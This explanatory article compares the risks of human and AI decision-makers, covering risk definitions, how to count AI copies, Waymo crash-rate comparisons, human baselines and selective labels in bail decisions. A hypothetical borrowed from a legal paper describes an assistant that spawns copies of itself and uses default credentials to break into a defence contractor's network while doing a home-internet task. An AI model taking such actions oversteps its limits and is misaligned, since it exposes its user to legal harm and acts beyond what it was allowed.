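# When comparing the risks of human decision-makers with those of AI systems is meaningful

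## What is being compared when a person is called more or less dangerous than an AI system?

The claim that a person is more or less dangerous than an artificial intelligence (AI) system means different things in different discussions. When an organisation gives an AI system work that only people used to do, such as driving taxis, reading medical scans or writing software, someone usually asks whether the system is safer than the person. In arguments about the long-term future, some writers most fear AI systems, while others most fear the people who will own them. Writers commenting on public figures also make the comparison when they use the vocabulary of AI safety to describe a person.

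### The terms

A decision-maker is a person or AI system whose choices affect others, whether or not anyone reviews those choices first. A radiologist is one, and so is a program that marks suspicious scans for the radiologist to check. The term is broader than "AI agent", for which *The AI Agent Index* (2025) found no widely accepted definition. The index loosely describes agents as systems that can reach a goal without exact instructions, affect the world with little human mediation, and act as if they had an objective. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, likewise distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act. A program that only makes recommendations is hardly an agent by these criteria, but it is still a decision-maker if people tend to follow them.

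"Risk" has several senses, and people switch between them when they talk about dangerous people and dangerous machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five. Risk can mean an unwanted event that may or may not happen (lung cancer is a risk of smoking), the cause of such an event (smoking is a health risk), or the event's probability. It can also mean that a decision is made with known probabilities, such as a bet on fair dice. In many disciplines, risk now means the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, a sense that entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of reactor safety. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it more loosely as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm".

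Since most decisions can go wrong in more than one way, the full expression is a sum over the possible harms:

$$R = \sum_i p_i h_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of harm $i$ and $h_i$ is its size. Suppose that a loan officer has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing an applicant, which costs the applicant 1,000 euros, and a 0.1% chance of leaking the applicant's bank details, which costs 20,000 euros. The risk per application is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.001 × 20,000, or 10 + 20 = 30 euros. The leak is ten times rarer than the wrong refusal and contributes twice as much.

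According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers think technical definitions of this sort leave too much out. The formula gives the same value to the certain loss of one life and to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a thousand lives, and many people would not treat those alike. It also needs a single scale for very different harms, and choosing that scale is partly a moral judgment. The formula is still useful because it makes a speaker state both the probability and the size of the harm.

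When people call something dangerous, they often mean only that the harm would be severe or only that it is likely. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes risk from hazard, a condition that can lead to harm. A deadly virus in a well-guarded freezer is a grave hazard but may be a small risk. Someone who calls an AI system more dangerous than a politician may mean that the system could do greater harm, while someone who denies it may mean that the politician is more likely to do some, so they don't necessarily disagree.

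A decision-maker, whether a person or an AI system, has no single level of risk. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) attributes risk to the use of a system for a particular decision. The risk depends on how much weight the system's output has beside other evidence, how severe and how probable the harm from an error would be, and whether anyone would notice the error in time. A language model that is harmless when it drafts party invitations may be lethal when it sets drug doses. A person's risk also depends on the task, so a poor surgeon may be a safe accountant.

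Exposure is the number of opportunities to do harm, such as miles driven or cases decided. If the risk per decision is a constant $r$, then $N$ decisions carry a total risk of $N \times r$. Much confusion about the risks of people and machines comes from quoting $r$ for one and $N \times r$ for the other.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment more broadly, as a propensity to act in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and adds that these may be the values of developers, users, a community or society. Under this broader definition, a system could do what its developer intends and still count as misaligned with the public.

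Misalignment is also different from risk. A misaligned system can be too weak to hurt anybody, and an aligned one can still be dangerous. Khlaaf argues that AI developers have confused whether a system does what they intended with whether it is safe, whereas safety engineers ask what harm it does to others even when it works as specified. In her example, the designers of a self-driving car want it to move into the correct lane before a turn. They must write a separate safety requirement that forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if that would force other road users to brake or swerve sharply.

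### Three uses of the comparison

Someone choosing between a person and an AI system for a task is making a narrow claim that one of them would do less harm on these cases, under these conditions. Evidence can in principle settle that claim, because both can attempt the same work while someone counts the errors. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example from evaluating bids for a contract. Two human reviewers used to assess the bids together, and the new process pairs a human with an AI reviewer. The human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the mixed pairs 2.8%. The paper uses this result to argue that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

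The two percentages alone support a weaker conclusion than that. A rate of inconsistency does not measure how much harm a bad award causes, and two reviewers can agree on the wrong bid. Both figures also describe pairs, so they give no estimate for an AI reviewer working alone.

European transport regulators apply a similar rule, known in French as *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), which requires that a new system bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that AI developers who reason this way choose different baselines, including human performance, and that total risk can gradually rise undetected if the baseline shifts over time. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI systems fall under the ordinary standards for safety-critical technology, whether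 or not they are meant to replace human work, because they fail in ways that are difficult to predict and unlike the ways people fail. If that is right, outperforming a person cannot excuse a system from those standards. An evaluator can still apply both tests, as in the tender case, which sets a fixed ceiling of 5% on the inconsistency that the AI reviewer may introduce.

Ranking threats differs from choosing whether a person or an AI system should do a task. A government deciding whether to worry more about AI systems or ambitious people compares the total harm it expects from each over some period, and it may well guard against both. Analysts have long made such comparisons for energy. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* cites the numerical comparison of nuclear power with fossil fuels, in which "risk" usually means the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be.

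A ranking of people and AI systems by danger can draw on more than error counts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses base rates (how often an event has happened before), past cases and expert judgment to estimate the risk in a scenario without large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and then estimates how much the models add. This procedure does not apply straightforwardly to scenarios in which AI systems escape human control, because those have no baseline without AI. Experts can still estimate the risk, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts failure rates that engineers infer from long experience of a component with experts' estimates for a new type of component, which need continual revision. Comparing a historical frequency of human misconduct with a forecast for AI mixes these two kinds of estimate. Some philosophers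 would drop probability and call an event risky when it happens in possible worlds close to the actual one, but it is unclear how to measure that closeness.

Several writers have described a person or a company as a misaligned AI, by which they mean that it has a similar structure, such as a fixed aim, great capability and resistance to correction. Whether the analogy holds depends on whether the person or company has those features, and on whether the differences between people and AI systems undermine the conclusion. Error rates are not needed to make this kind of comparison and can't confirm or refute it.

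A dispute over an analogy from people to AI illustrates the test. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants its Claude models to have, likens Claude to an experienced senior professional, whom people trust to use judgment instead of following a rigid checklist. The Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* objects that professionals can lose their licences and be held liable, while Claude cannot. This could be a good objection even if Claude's judgment were excellent, because accountability is part of why people trust professionals.

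### The problem of the unit

A person is one agent, with one body and limited working hours. "An AI system" may mean a model (the trained program at the system's core), one running copy of it handling one user's request, or every copy in use at once.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user accepts an assistant's offer to speed up the home internet connection. A Claude agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and works alongside a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI comes to the user's home because one or more of these programs used default credentials to get onto a defence contractor's network. Are the Claudes one agent, since they began as identical copies, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory? Do the other company's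 models belong to the same agent, since they all acted together?

Arbel and colleagues argue that how to identify an AI system depends on the purpose of the law. To hold a human responsible, a court must trace the action to the person behind the AI, which they call "thin" identity. To deter the AI itself, the court needs "thick" identity, a stable unit with coherent goals that it can penalize. For humans, that unit is the body. An AI system's goals are not tied to a single physical object, and even one conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world. Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, which would hold property and so have something to lose. They write about liability, but anyone who quotes a risk "per AI system" must also decide what counts as one system.

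One way around the problem is to count decisions instead of decision-makers. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers a similar approach to forecasting how many AI minds there will be. Individual minds are hard to count when operators can clone them or move them between machines, and they can't be identified by their hardware when the same hardware runs several models. Counting the computation done avoids the question of identity, but someone must then work out what the resulting number means.

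Whether a person or an AI system counts as more dangerous can depend on whether risk is measured per decision or per decision-maker. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 1,000 patients a year and gets 2% of them wrong, which makes 20 errors. An AI system diagnoses a million patients and gets 1% wrong, which makes 10,000 errors. If every error does the same harm, the AI system is half as risky as the doctor per decision but 500 times as risky per decision-maker.

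| Unit | Cases a year | Error rate | Errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| One AI copy, if 1,000 copies share the work equally | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| A thousand doctors | 1,000,000 | 2% | 20,000 |
| All copies of the AI system | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 |

A patient choosing between a doctor and the AI system needs the error rate per decision, which is 2% for the doctor and 1% for the AI system. So does a health service deciding who should handle all million cases a year, because a thousand doctors would make 20,000 errors and the AI system would make 10,000. The AI system's total is 500 times that of a single doctor, which matters to a safety inspector deciding where to direct limited attention but is no reason to prefer the doctor. Making one doctor perfect would prevent 20 errors a year, while cutting the AI system's error rate from 1% to 0.9% would prevent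 1,000. A faulty update that raised the rate to 1.1% would add 1,000.

The factor of 500 also disappears when errors are counted per copy. Each of the 1,000 copies makes 10 errors a year, half as many as the doctor, though nothing has changed for the patients. Whether to count copies or the whole model depends on what one wants to act on. A hospital can switch off the copy it runs, but a flaw in the model is present in every copy. Anthropic describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", because many people send it messages with different intentions, and suggests imagining 1,000 users who all ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas. Anthropic also warns that Claude's errors can repeat across conversations. The model is therefore the better unit for questions about design, and its nearest human counterpart may be the author of a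 clinical guideline that thousands of doctors follow.

"Half as risky" depends on two assumptions that would need checking in a real comparison. The first is that errors are equally harmful. If the AI system's average error did more than twice the harm of the doctor's, the AI system would be riskier per decision. The second is that the AI system takes over cases that doctors would otherwise have handled. A cheap system may instead reach patients whom no doctor would have seen. Its 10,000 errors would then not replace any doctor's errors, and the relevant comparison would be with what happens to those patients without a diagnosis.

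A person and an AI system with equal rates, harms and exposure may still not be equally dangerous. Their error modes, the characteristic ways each goes wrong, may differ, so that colleagues can foresee and catch one's mistakes more easily than the other's. One may have more social influence, the power to change what other people believe or do, and so cause harm well beyond the cases it decides. Containment, which means limiting, correcting, removing or shutting down a decision-maker, may also be easier for one than for the other.

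## What makes a comparison of accident rates fair?

An accident rate requires both a count of harmful events and a measure of exposure, and for most AI systems nobody has both. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the count in an incident database can rise because a technology has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because the press has taken an interest. Driverless cars are an exception because the law makes their operators report crashes and some of the mileage is public. Driving is also the task in which researchers have compared people and AI systems most closely.

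Waymo, which runs robotaxis, is the only operator that publishes detailed mileage. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It also reports that they were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% lower, or about 841 fewer crashes than expected at the benchmark rate over that distance. The count includes injuries to anyone inside or outside the Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault.

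The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its paper, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reports that the cars were involved in crashes at a rate 68% lower than human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 75%. This figure covers every crash that a person would probably have reported to the police, most of which hurt nobody. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The agreement is reassuring, but both results depend on a series of adjustments, some of which matter a good deal.

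### Counting the same events

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles. Until June 2025 this requirement covered almost any physical contact. One report that Teoh and colleagues read was about a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those crashes. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's velocity changed by less than one mile per hour.

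Teoh and colleagues therefore counted only the driverless crashes that a person would have reported. They started with 1,692 records from Waymo and other companies and merged duplicates to get 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents off public roads, those in which a human had been driving for some time, and trivial contacts, such as a parking-gate arm touching a car. That left 736 usable reports. The researchers read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about the same event in an ordinary car without costly sensors or a well-known name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 reports, 64 of which involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

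The published counts show how much this step affects the comparison. Driverless Waymo cars account for 372 of the 736 reports, and human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles.

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Against the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every usable report | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
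| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The same cars on the same miles look much worse or much better than human drivers, depending on which Waymo crashes are counted. The first row is clearly unfair because it compares every Waymo scrape with only the human crashes that reached the police. Choosing between the other two rows takes judgment, and Teoh and colleagues counted the doubtful cases against Waymo. Their coding also fits separate evidence in the federal files, which mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes coded "yes", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 16% of the rest. Still, they say the subjectivity of this coding may be the study's main limitation. The companies write the crash narratives, often in vague terms, and redact parts of nearly all of them.

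Another way to deal with people's silence about their own crashes is to raise the human count, as Waymo does for its injury figure. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, which means that the reported ones are 68% of the total. If Waymo raised the benchmark by dividing it by 0.68, the benchmark without that step is

$$3.77 \times 0.68 \approx 2.56$$

and the reduction becomes

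$$1 - \frac{0.67}{2.56} \approx 0.74$$

Correcting for unreported human crashes moves the result from about 74% lower than the human rate to 82% lower. The correction is reasonable, because leaving it out would treat those crashes as if they had never happened. But a single national percentage may not suit every city, and Waymo says that it is hard to put a margin of error on it. Waymo did not apply this correction when it compared crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle. Its cars were in 0.29 such crashes per million miles, against 1.61 for human drivers, which is also 82% lower.

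Studies can also easily compare crashes with crashed vehicles by mistake. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. They have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and then collides with somebody outside its fleet has had one crash in 100 miles. It looks twice as dangerous as the humans, although each of the three drivers had one collision in 100 miles. Counting crashed vehicles for both humans and driverless cars corrects the mistake. In the US as a whole, this raises the human rate by a factor of 1.8, according to *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for such studies.

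### Matching the driving

A mile on a quiet suburban street carries a different crash risk from a mile through a city centre at midnight. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the IIHS study period, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeways and interstates from both the human crashes and the human mileage. Still, nearly half of the Waymo crashes happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, although the limit is missing from many of the human records. The researchers could not adjust for this difference because nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit for these areas. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot correct for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

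Location matters more than any of this. Waymo builds its benchmark from the counties where its cars operate, then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where they drive most, since dense areas tend to have more crashes per mile. Teoh and colleagues used whole urbanized areas, which for San Francisco includes Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo's cars stayed roughly within San Francisco itself in those years. The effect is visible when the human injury-crash rates from Teoh and colleagues, divided by 0.68 to allow for under-reporting, are compared with Waymo's benchmarks.

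| City | Waymo's human benchmark, injury crashes per million miles | Human rate from Teoh and colleagues, divided by 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 2.57 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.12 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.88 |

The two teams' figures for Phoenix and Los Angeles agree closely, which suggests that the teams are measuring much the same thing. Their figures for San Francisco differ by a factor of more than three. Replacing 6.71 with 1.88 for San Francisco alone would cut Waymo's overall reduction from 82% to about 71%, and also dropping the under-reporting correction would lower it to about 57%. Waymo's cars still do better than human drivers, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on which streets count as "the same area".

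Waymo's choice is probably the closer match, since its cars carry passengers around the city, not the whole Bay Area. The mismatch may also explain why the IIHS study found Waymo's crash rate to be 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller gap in San Francisco. The gap would also look smaller if the human rate for the whole region understated how often people crash in the city.

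Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and newer cars have better safety equipment. To separate the effect of the driver from that of the vehicle, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied liability claims over 25 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for those from model years 2018 to 2021. Property damage claims were 88% and 86% lower, respectively. The age of human-driven vehicles therefore seems to explain only a little of the difference, though the injury comparison is based on just two claims against Waymo.

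Finally, a driverless car is often empty. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars in their sample had nobody inside. Of those 31 crashes, 25 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 in which the car was occupied. Nobody can be injured inside an empty car, so a lower rate of injury crashes is partly a result of carrying fewer people. Whether to adjust for this depends on the question. A city official who wants fewer injuries overall can count it as a benefit, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi is no safer because the robotaxi drove other miles empty. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that its rate of crashes with an open airbag is lower by about as much as its rate of injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't account for most of the result.

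### The mix of crashes

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for automated driving system), Jang (2026) avoids the problem of exposure by looking only at crashes that have already happened and examining what kind they were. This doesn't require mileage data, so the November 2026 study can include companies that don't disclose their mileage.

Jang assembled 2,450 incidents from the federal reports and compared the 828 that occurred between 2021 and 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes from the same years. The main comparisons use only the driverless cases, which number 576 or 456 depending on whether a car with a remote operator counts as driverless. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify each narrative into one of the crash types that federal statisticians use. To decide which incidents were serious enough to include, Jang tried several versions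 of both an objective test (an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment) and a "reasonable person" test like the one at IIHS. Jang accepted a difference only if it appeared under every version of both tests.

In every specification, two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large. These ranges use the broader definition of "driverless", and the narrower one gives lower ratios. The single-vehicle result is more reliable because the model tended to put too many driverless crashes in that category, which would shrink the measured difference. The federal files contain no field that could check the model's coding of turns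 across a path, and Jang could rule out coding error as the explanation for that result in only some of the comparisons.

Other apparent differences disappeared. In one version of the test, for example, the share of backing crashes looked ten times as large among driverless cars as among human drivers. That version counted any crash after which a vehicle was towed, and operators tow a driverless car whenever it can't continue on its own, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted only crashes after which the other party's vehicle was towed, the sample contained no backing crashes.

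Jang also estimated the effect of empty cars. Someone was injured in 65.6% of the human crashes and 28.1% of the driverless ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 43.8%, which narrows the gap to 21.8 points. Empty cars account for (37.5 − 21.8) / 37.5, or about 42%, of the apparent difference in severity. The adjustment is imperfect because a car with a paying passenger may take different routes at different hours from one returning to its depot, and only 80 of the driverless crashes involved an occupied car.

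These results don't measure how often driverless cars crash. If a fleet had twice as many crashes of every type, its mix and every ratio in the study would stay the same. The 42% is a share of the severity gap among crashes that have already happened, so subtracting it from Waymo's 82% would be a mistake. The rate data, by Waymo's count, show 2 single-vehicle injury crashes where the human benchmark predicts 72, and 88 front-to-rear ones where it predicts 169. Front-to-rear collisions therefore make up a larger share of Waymo's injury crashes than of the benchmark's, even though Waymo's cars have about half as many per mile.

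### What the miles can show about deaths

Deaths are what people fear most from cars, and they are rare enough that even a very large fleet says little about them. The usual tool is the "rule of three". If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of seeing none in $n$ miles is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

The probability of a clean record is $e^{-\lambda n}$, which equals 0.05 when $\lambda n = \ln 20$, or very nearly 3. A true rate above $3/n$ would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so $3/n$ is an upper bound on the rate with 95% confidence.

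Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash of an automated vehicle in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Over Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 / 50 million, or 60 fatal crashes per billion miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 fatal-crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 22 per billion. The absence of fatal crashes is therefore compatible with a rate well above the human one. Human drivers would average about 1.1 such crashes over the same distance, and would have none about a third of the time.

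A clean record of about 136 million miles would bring the bound down to the human rate. Waymo has now driven about twice that distance, 271.3 million miles, but the clean record covers only the years to 2024, so applying the rule to the full distance requires counting any fatal crashes since then. Waymo does not report these separately because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. It does publish a combined rate for crashes with a serious injury or a death, which is 95% below the benchmark and works out to 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. At most three crashes were therefore fatal, apart from any for which Waymo could not obtain a police report. The numerator in the rule rises from 3 to about 4.7 with one fatal crash, 6.3 with two and 7.8 with three. Over 271.3 million miles, the upper bound would be below 22 per billion with zero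 or one fatal crash and above it with two or three.

Showing that a fleet is much safer than people takes even more miles. A rate 80% below the human one would be 4.4 fatal crashes per billion miles, and a fleet would have to drive about 680 million miles without a fatal crash to establish it. A fleet with that rate would average three fatal crashes over that distance, so it would most likely fail the test.

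Deaths may not fall in step with injuries, because, as Scanlon and colleagues caution, the causes of minor crashes are not necessarily common in severe ones. Waymo argues that its cars avoid the leading causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding, drunk driving and distraction, and cites its own reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths. But the reconstructed crashes were all ones that people had, so the simulations cannot show whether driverless cars would have fatal crashes of a kind that human drivers don't.

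### Objections and replies

Some critics accept the accident figures but object to using human drivers as the standard. Streetsblog USA calls the human bar "way too low" in its headline. Teoh and colleagues partly agree that a lower accident rate than humans' does not make a driverless fleet "safe", because the human rate includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Waymo answers that it wants to know how its cars change the roads as they are, and that no one can calculate a local rate for sober, attentive drivers because no one knows how many miles they drive. Waymo's reasoning seems right for measuring the effect on a city's roads, but it doesn't settle what standard the law should hold driverless cars to.

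The data also come largely from the company under examination. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe a tension between access and independence, because the operator has the best information about exposure but also an interest in the outcome. Waymo's crash reports are public, anyone can download its mileage and list of crashes, and concealing an injury crash would break a federal order. The IIHS team reached a similar result by a different method, but its independence was limited. It used Waymo's mileage without verifying it, so an error there would affect both results equally, and two of its three members wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo employees.

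A Waymo car's accident rate may also depend on human help, because its software can request information from a human agent in unusual situations. Waymo says that this has been part of the design from the beginning and that an outside audit found the practice in line with industry standards. That answer is enough for a passenger, who gets the software and the agents together, but not for someone who wants to know how the software would drive alone, because nobody has measured its accident rate without the agents.

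Safer cars could cause more crashes overall if they added enough traffic. Waymo answers that its cars would have to increase total mileage by over 80% for that to happen, but this does not follow from the crash rates. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, so a Waymo car can drive 5.6 miles for every human mile it replaces before injury crashes increase. If every ride replaced a car trip, even a fleet that ran empty half the time would be far below that limit. But a ride that replaces a bus journey or a walk may remove no car miles at all, in which case every mile adds some risk. The net effect depends on which trips the cars replace, which crash rates do not measure.

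A good record does not automatically carry over to a new city or a new version of the software. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, observes that a population of human drivers changes slowly, while each software release changes the insured risk at once in every car that receives it. Using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities, Jang estimated that an insurer should give a city's own record a weight of between 0.12 and 0.46, with the remainder going to the pooled record of all four. Even with that much data, the best estimate for each city relied more on the pooled record than on the city's own. Waymo pools its software versions to get enough crashes to analyse, and says that it tests each new release separately before putting it on the road. This is sensible, but it means that the published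 rate describes an average of past versions rather than the current one.

### Conditions for a fair rate

In January 2024, a group of specialists from universities, insurers and driverless-car companies met in Washington to agree on how to compare the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. The result was the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, whose fifteen recommendations cover a study's validity, transparency and interpretation. Most would apply equally well to comparing judges or doctors with an AI system, with rates calculated per case instead of per mile.

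A fair comparison has to start with a definite claim, and Lin and colleagues warn against starting with whatever data happen to exist. California, for example, has long collected reports of how often a test car's automation was switched off and a human took over. The state's motor vehicle department says that these reports describe each company's own activity and are not a direct comparison between companies. A company that tests on harder streets could easily have more takeovers. Once the claim is set, Scanlon and colleagues ask that the events and the exposure be compatible on both sides. This rules out comparing all contacts with only police-reported crashes, or driving on city streets with driving on freeways. Where the match is still imperfect, they recommend showing how the answer changes under other assumptions, or choosing the assumption less favourable to the new system, as was done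 when "maybe" was treated as "yes".

Comparing miles per crash can mislead, so Scanlon and colleagues recommend crashes per mile. In an example that Waymo quotes from the checklist, one system goes 1 million miles between crashes where people go 750,000, and another goes 500,000 where people go 250,000. Both systems go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than people do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than people and the second has 50% fewer.

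A result also needs a margin of error, and its width depends largely on the smaller group. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's crash rate 3% higher than the human rate, based on two Waymo crashes in about half a million miles. More human miles would do almost nothing to make that estimate more precise. The conclusion should apply only to the places, period, software and crash severity that the data cover.

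Above all, a fair comparison requires published figures for exposure, such as miles driven. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS judged that ten crashes involving the robotaxi company Zoox were serious enough that a person would have reported them, but without Zoox's mileage, outsiders cannot tell whether ten is a good or bad record.

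## Which people should an AI system be measured against?

Waymo's human benchmark is an average over everyone who drives, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. An evaluator could instead compare its cars with professional drivers, with the taxi drivers they compete with for fares, or with people whose cars brake automatically. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people, so any of these groups could provide one. An AI system can easily do better than one baseline and worse than another.

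### Four possible baselines

Suppose a program examines photographs of moles and gives the wrong advice in 8% of cases. The human figures in this table are invented too.

| Who gives the advice | Wrong advice | The program alone (8%) is |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with no medical training | 35% | better |
| Family doctors | 12% | better |
| Dermatologists | 5% | worse |
| Family doctors who use the program | 6% | worse |

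The average person is a sensible baseline for driving, because most adults drive and driverless cars replace drivers in general. It is a poor baseline for medicine, because patients wouldn't otherwise seek care from an untrained adult. By comparing a medical AI system with experts, a buyer can learn whether it matches the best current practice, though many patients may not have access to that practice.

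For a decision about a particular clinic, the natural baseline is whoever does the work there now. If family doctors give the advice, replacing them with the program would cut errors from 12% to 8%, while letting them use it would cut errors to 6%. Comparing only the program with the doctors leaves out the second option, which is the better choice unless the doctors' time is worth more than the extra errors from replacing them.

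The error rate of a doctor using a program can't be calculated from their separate error rates, because it also depends on whether they make mistakes on the same cases and whose answer is used when they disagree. The pair can do worse than either alone if the doctor rejects good advice and accepts bad advice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, accordingly separates the question of how algorithms compare with human predictions from the question of how they affect judges' decisions.

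### Human baselines in AI tests

Developers and journalists often call a model "superhuman" because it has outscored some group of people on a test. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, reviewed 115 studies that set human baselines for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the difference between people and models reliably. Their checklist, which draws on measurement theory, covers how to design, carry out and report a human baseline. A careless baseline can make a model look either better or worse than people.

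*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, gives a good idea of what readers need to know about a human baseline. It asks developers to state how many people took the test, what their qualifications were and how the developer recruited them. Developers should also report the human scores, the test conditions (including what resources people could use) and any differences between the human test and the model's. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

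The number of people tested matters because the average of a small group is an imprecise estimate of how well such people perform in general. Suppose that ten experts average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of their average is 15/√10, or 4.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 81%. A model that scores 78% has beaten the average of these ten, but experts in general may still be better than the model. One of the ten may also have scored 90%, well above the model.

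*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against this standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report. Reporting may have improved since, but without these details, a claim that a model outperforms "experts" is hard to interpret.

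### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

A crash is visible whether a person or a computer was driving, but in many other jobs the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court or committed another crime. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls such data "selectively labeled" because the outcomes in them are partly a consequence of the human decision-makers' choices.

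Selective labels can mislead an algorithm. Suppose a judge releases defendants with long criminal records only if their families come to court and promise to look after them. Few of those released commit another crime. An algorithm trained on the records and the outcomes, but not on the families' promises, will infer that defendants with long records pose little risk and recommend releasing people whom the judge was right to hold.

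Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues dealt with the problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017, published in a journal in 2018) by using differences between judges. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release more of them than others.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 commit a crime or miss their court date. A stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 15 of them do so. An algorithm trained on other cases then picks out the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. If 6 of those 10 were among the 18, jailing all 10 would leave 80 people free, 12 of whom commit a crime or miss their court date. The algorithm would match the stricter judge's release rate with 12 failures instead of 15. Nobody has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, because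 the lenient judge released all 90.

This comparison can test the algorithm's choice of additional defendants to jail, but not its choice of whom to release, because no one knows what the lenient judge's 10 jailed defendants would have done if released. It also tests the judge and the algorithm together, since the judge chose the first 10 people to jail and the algorithm chose only the next 10.

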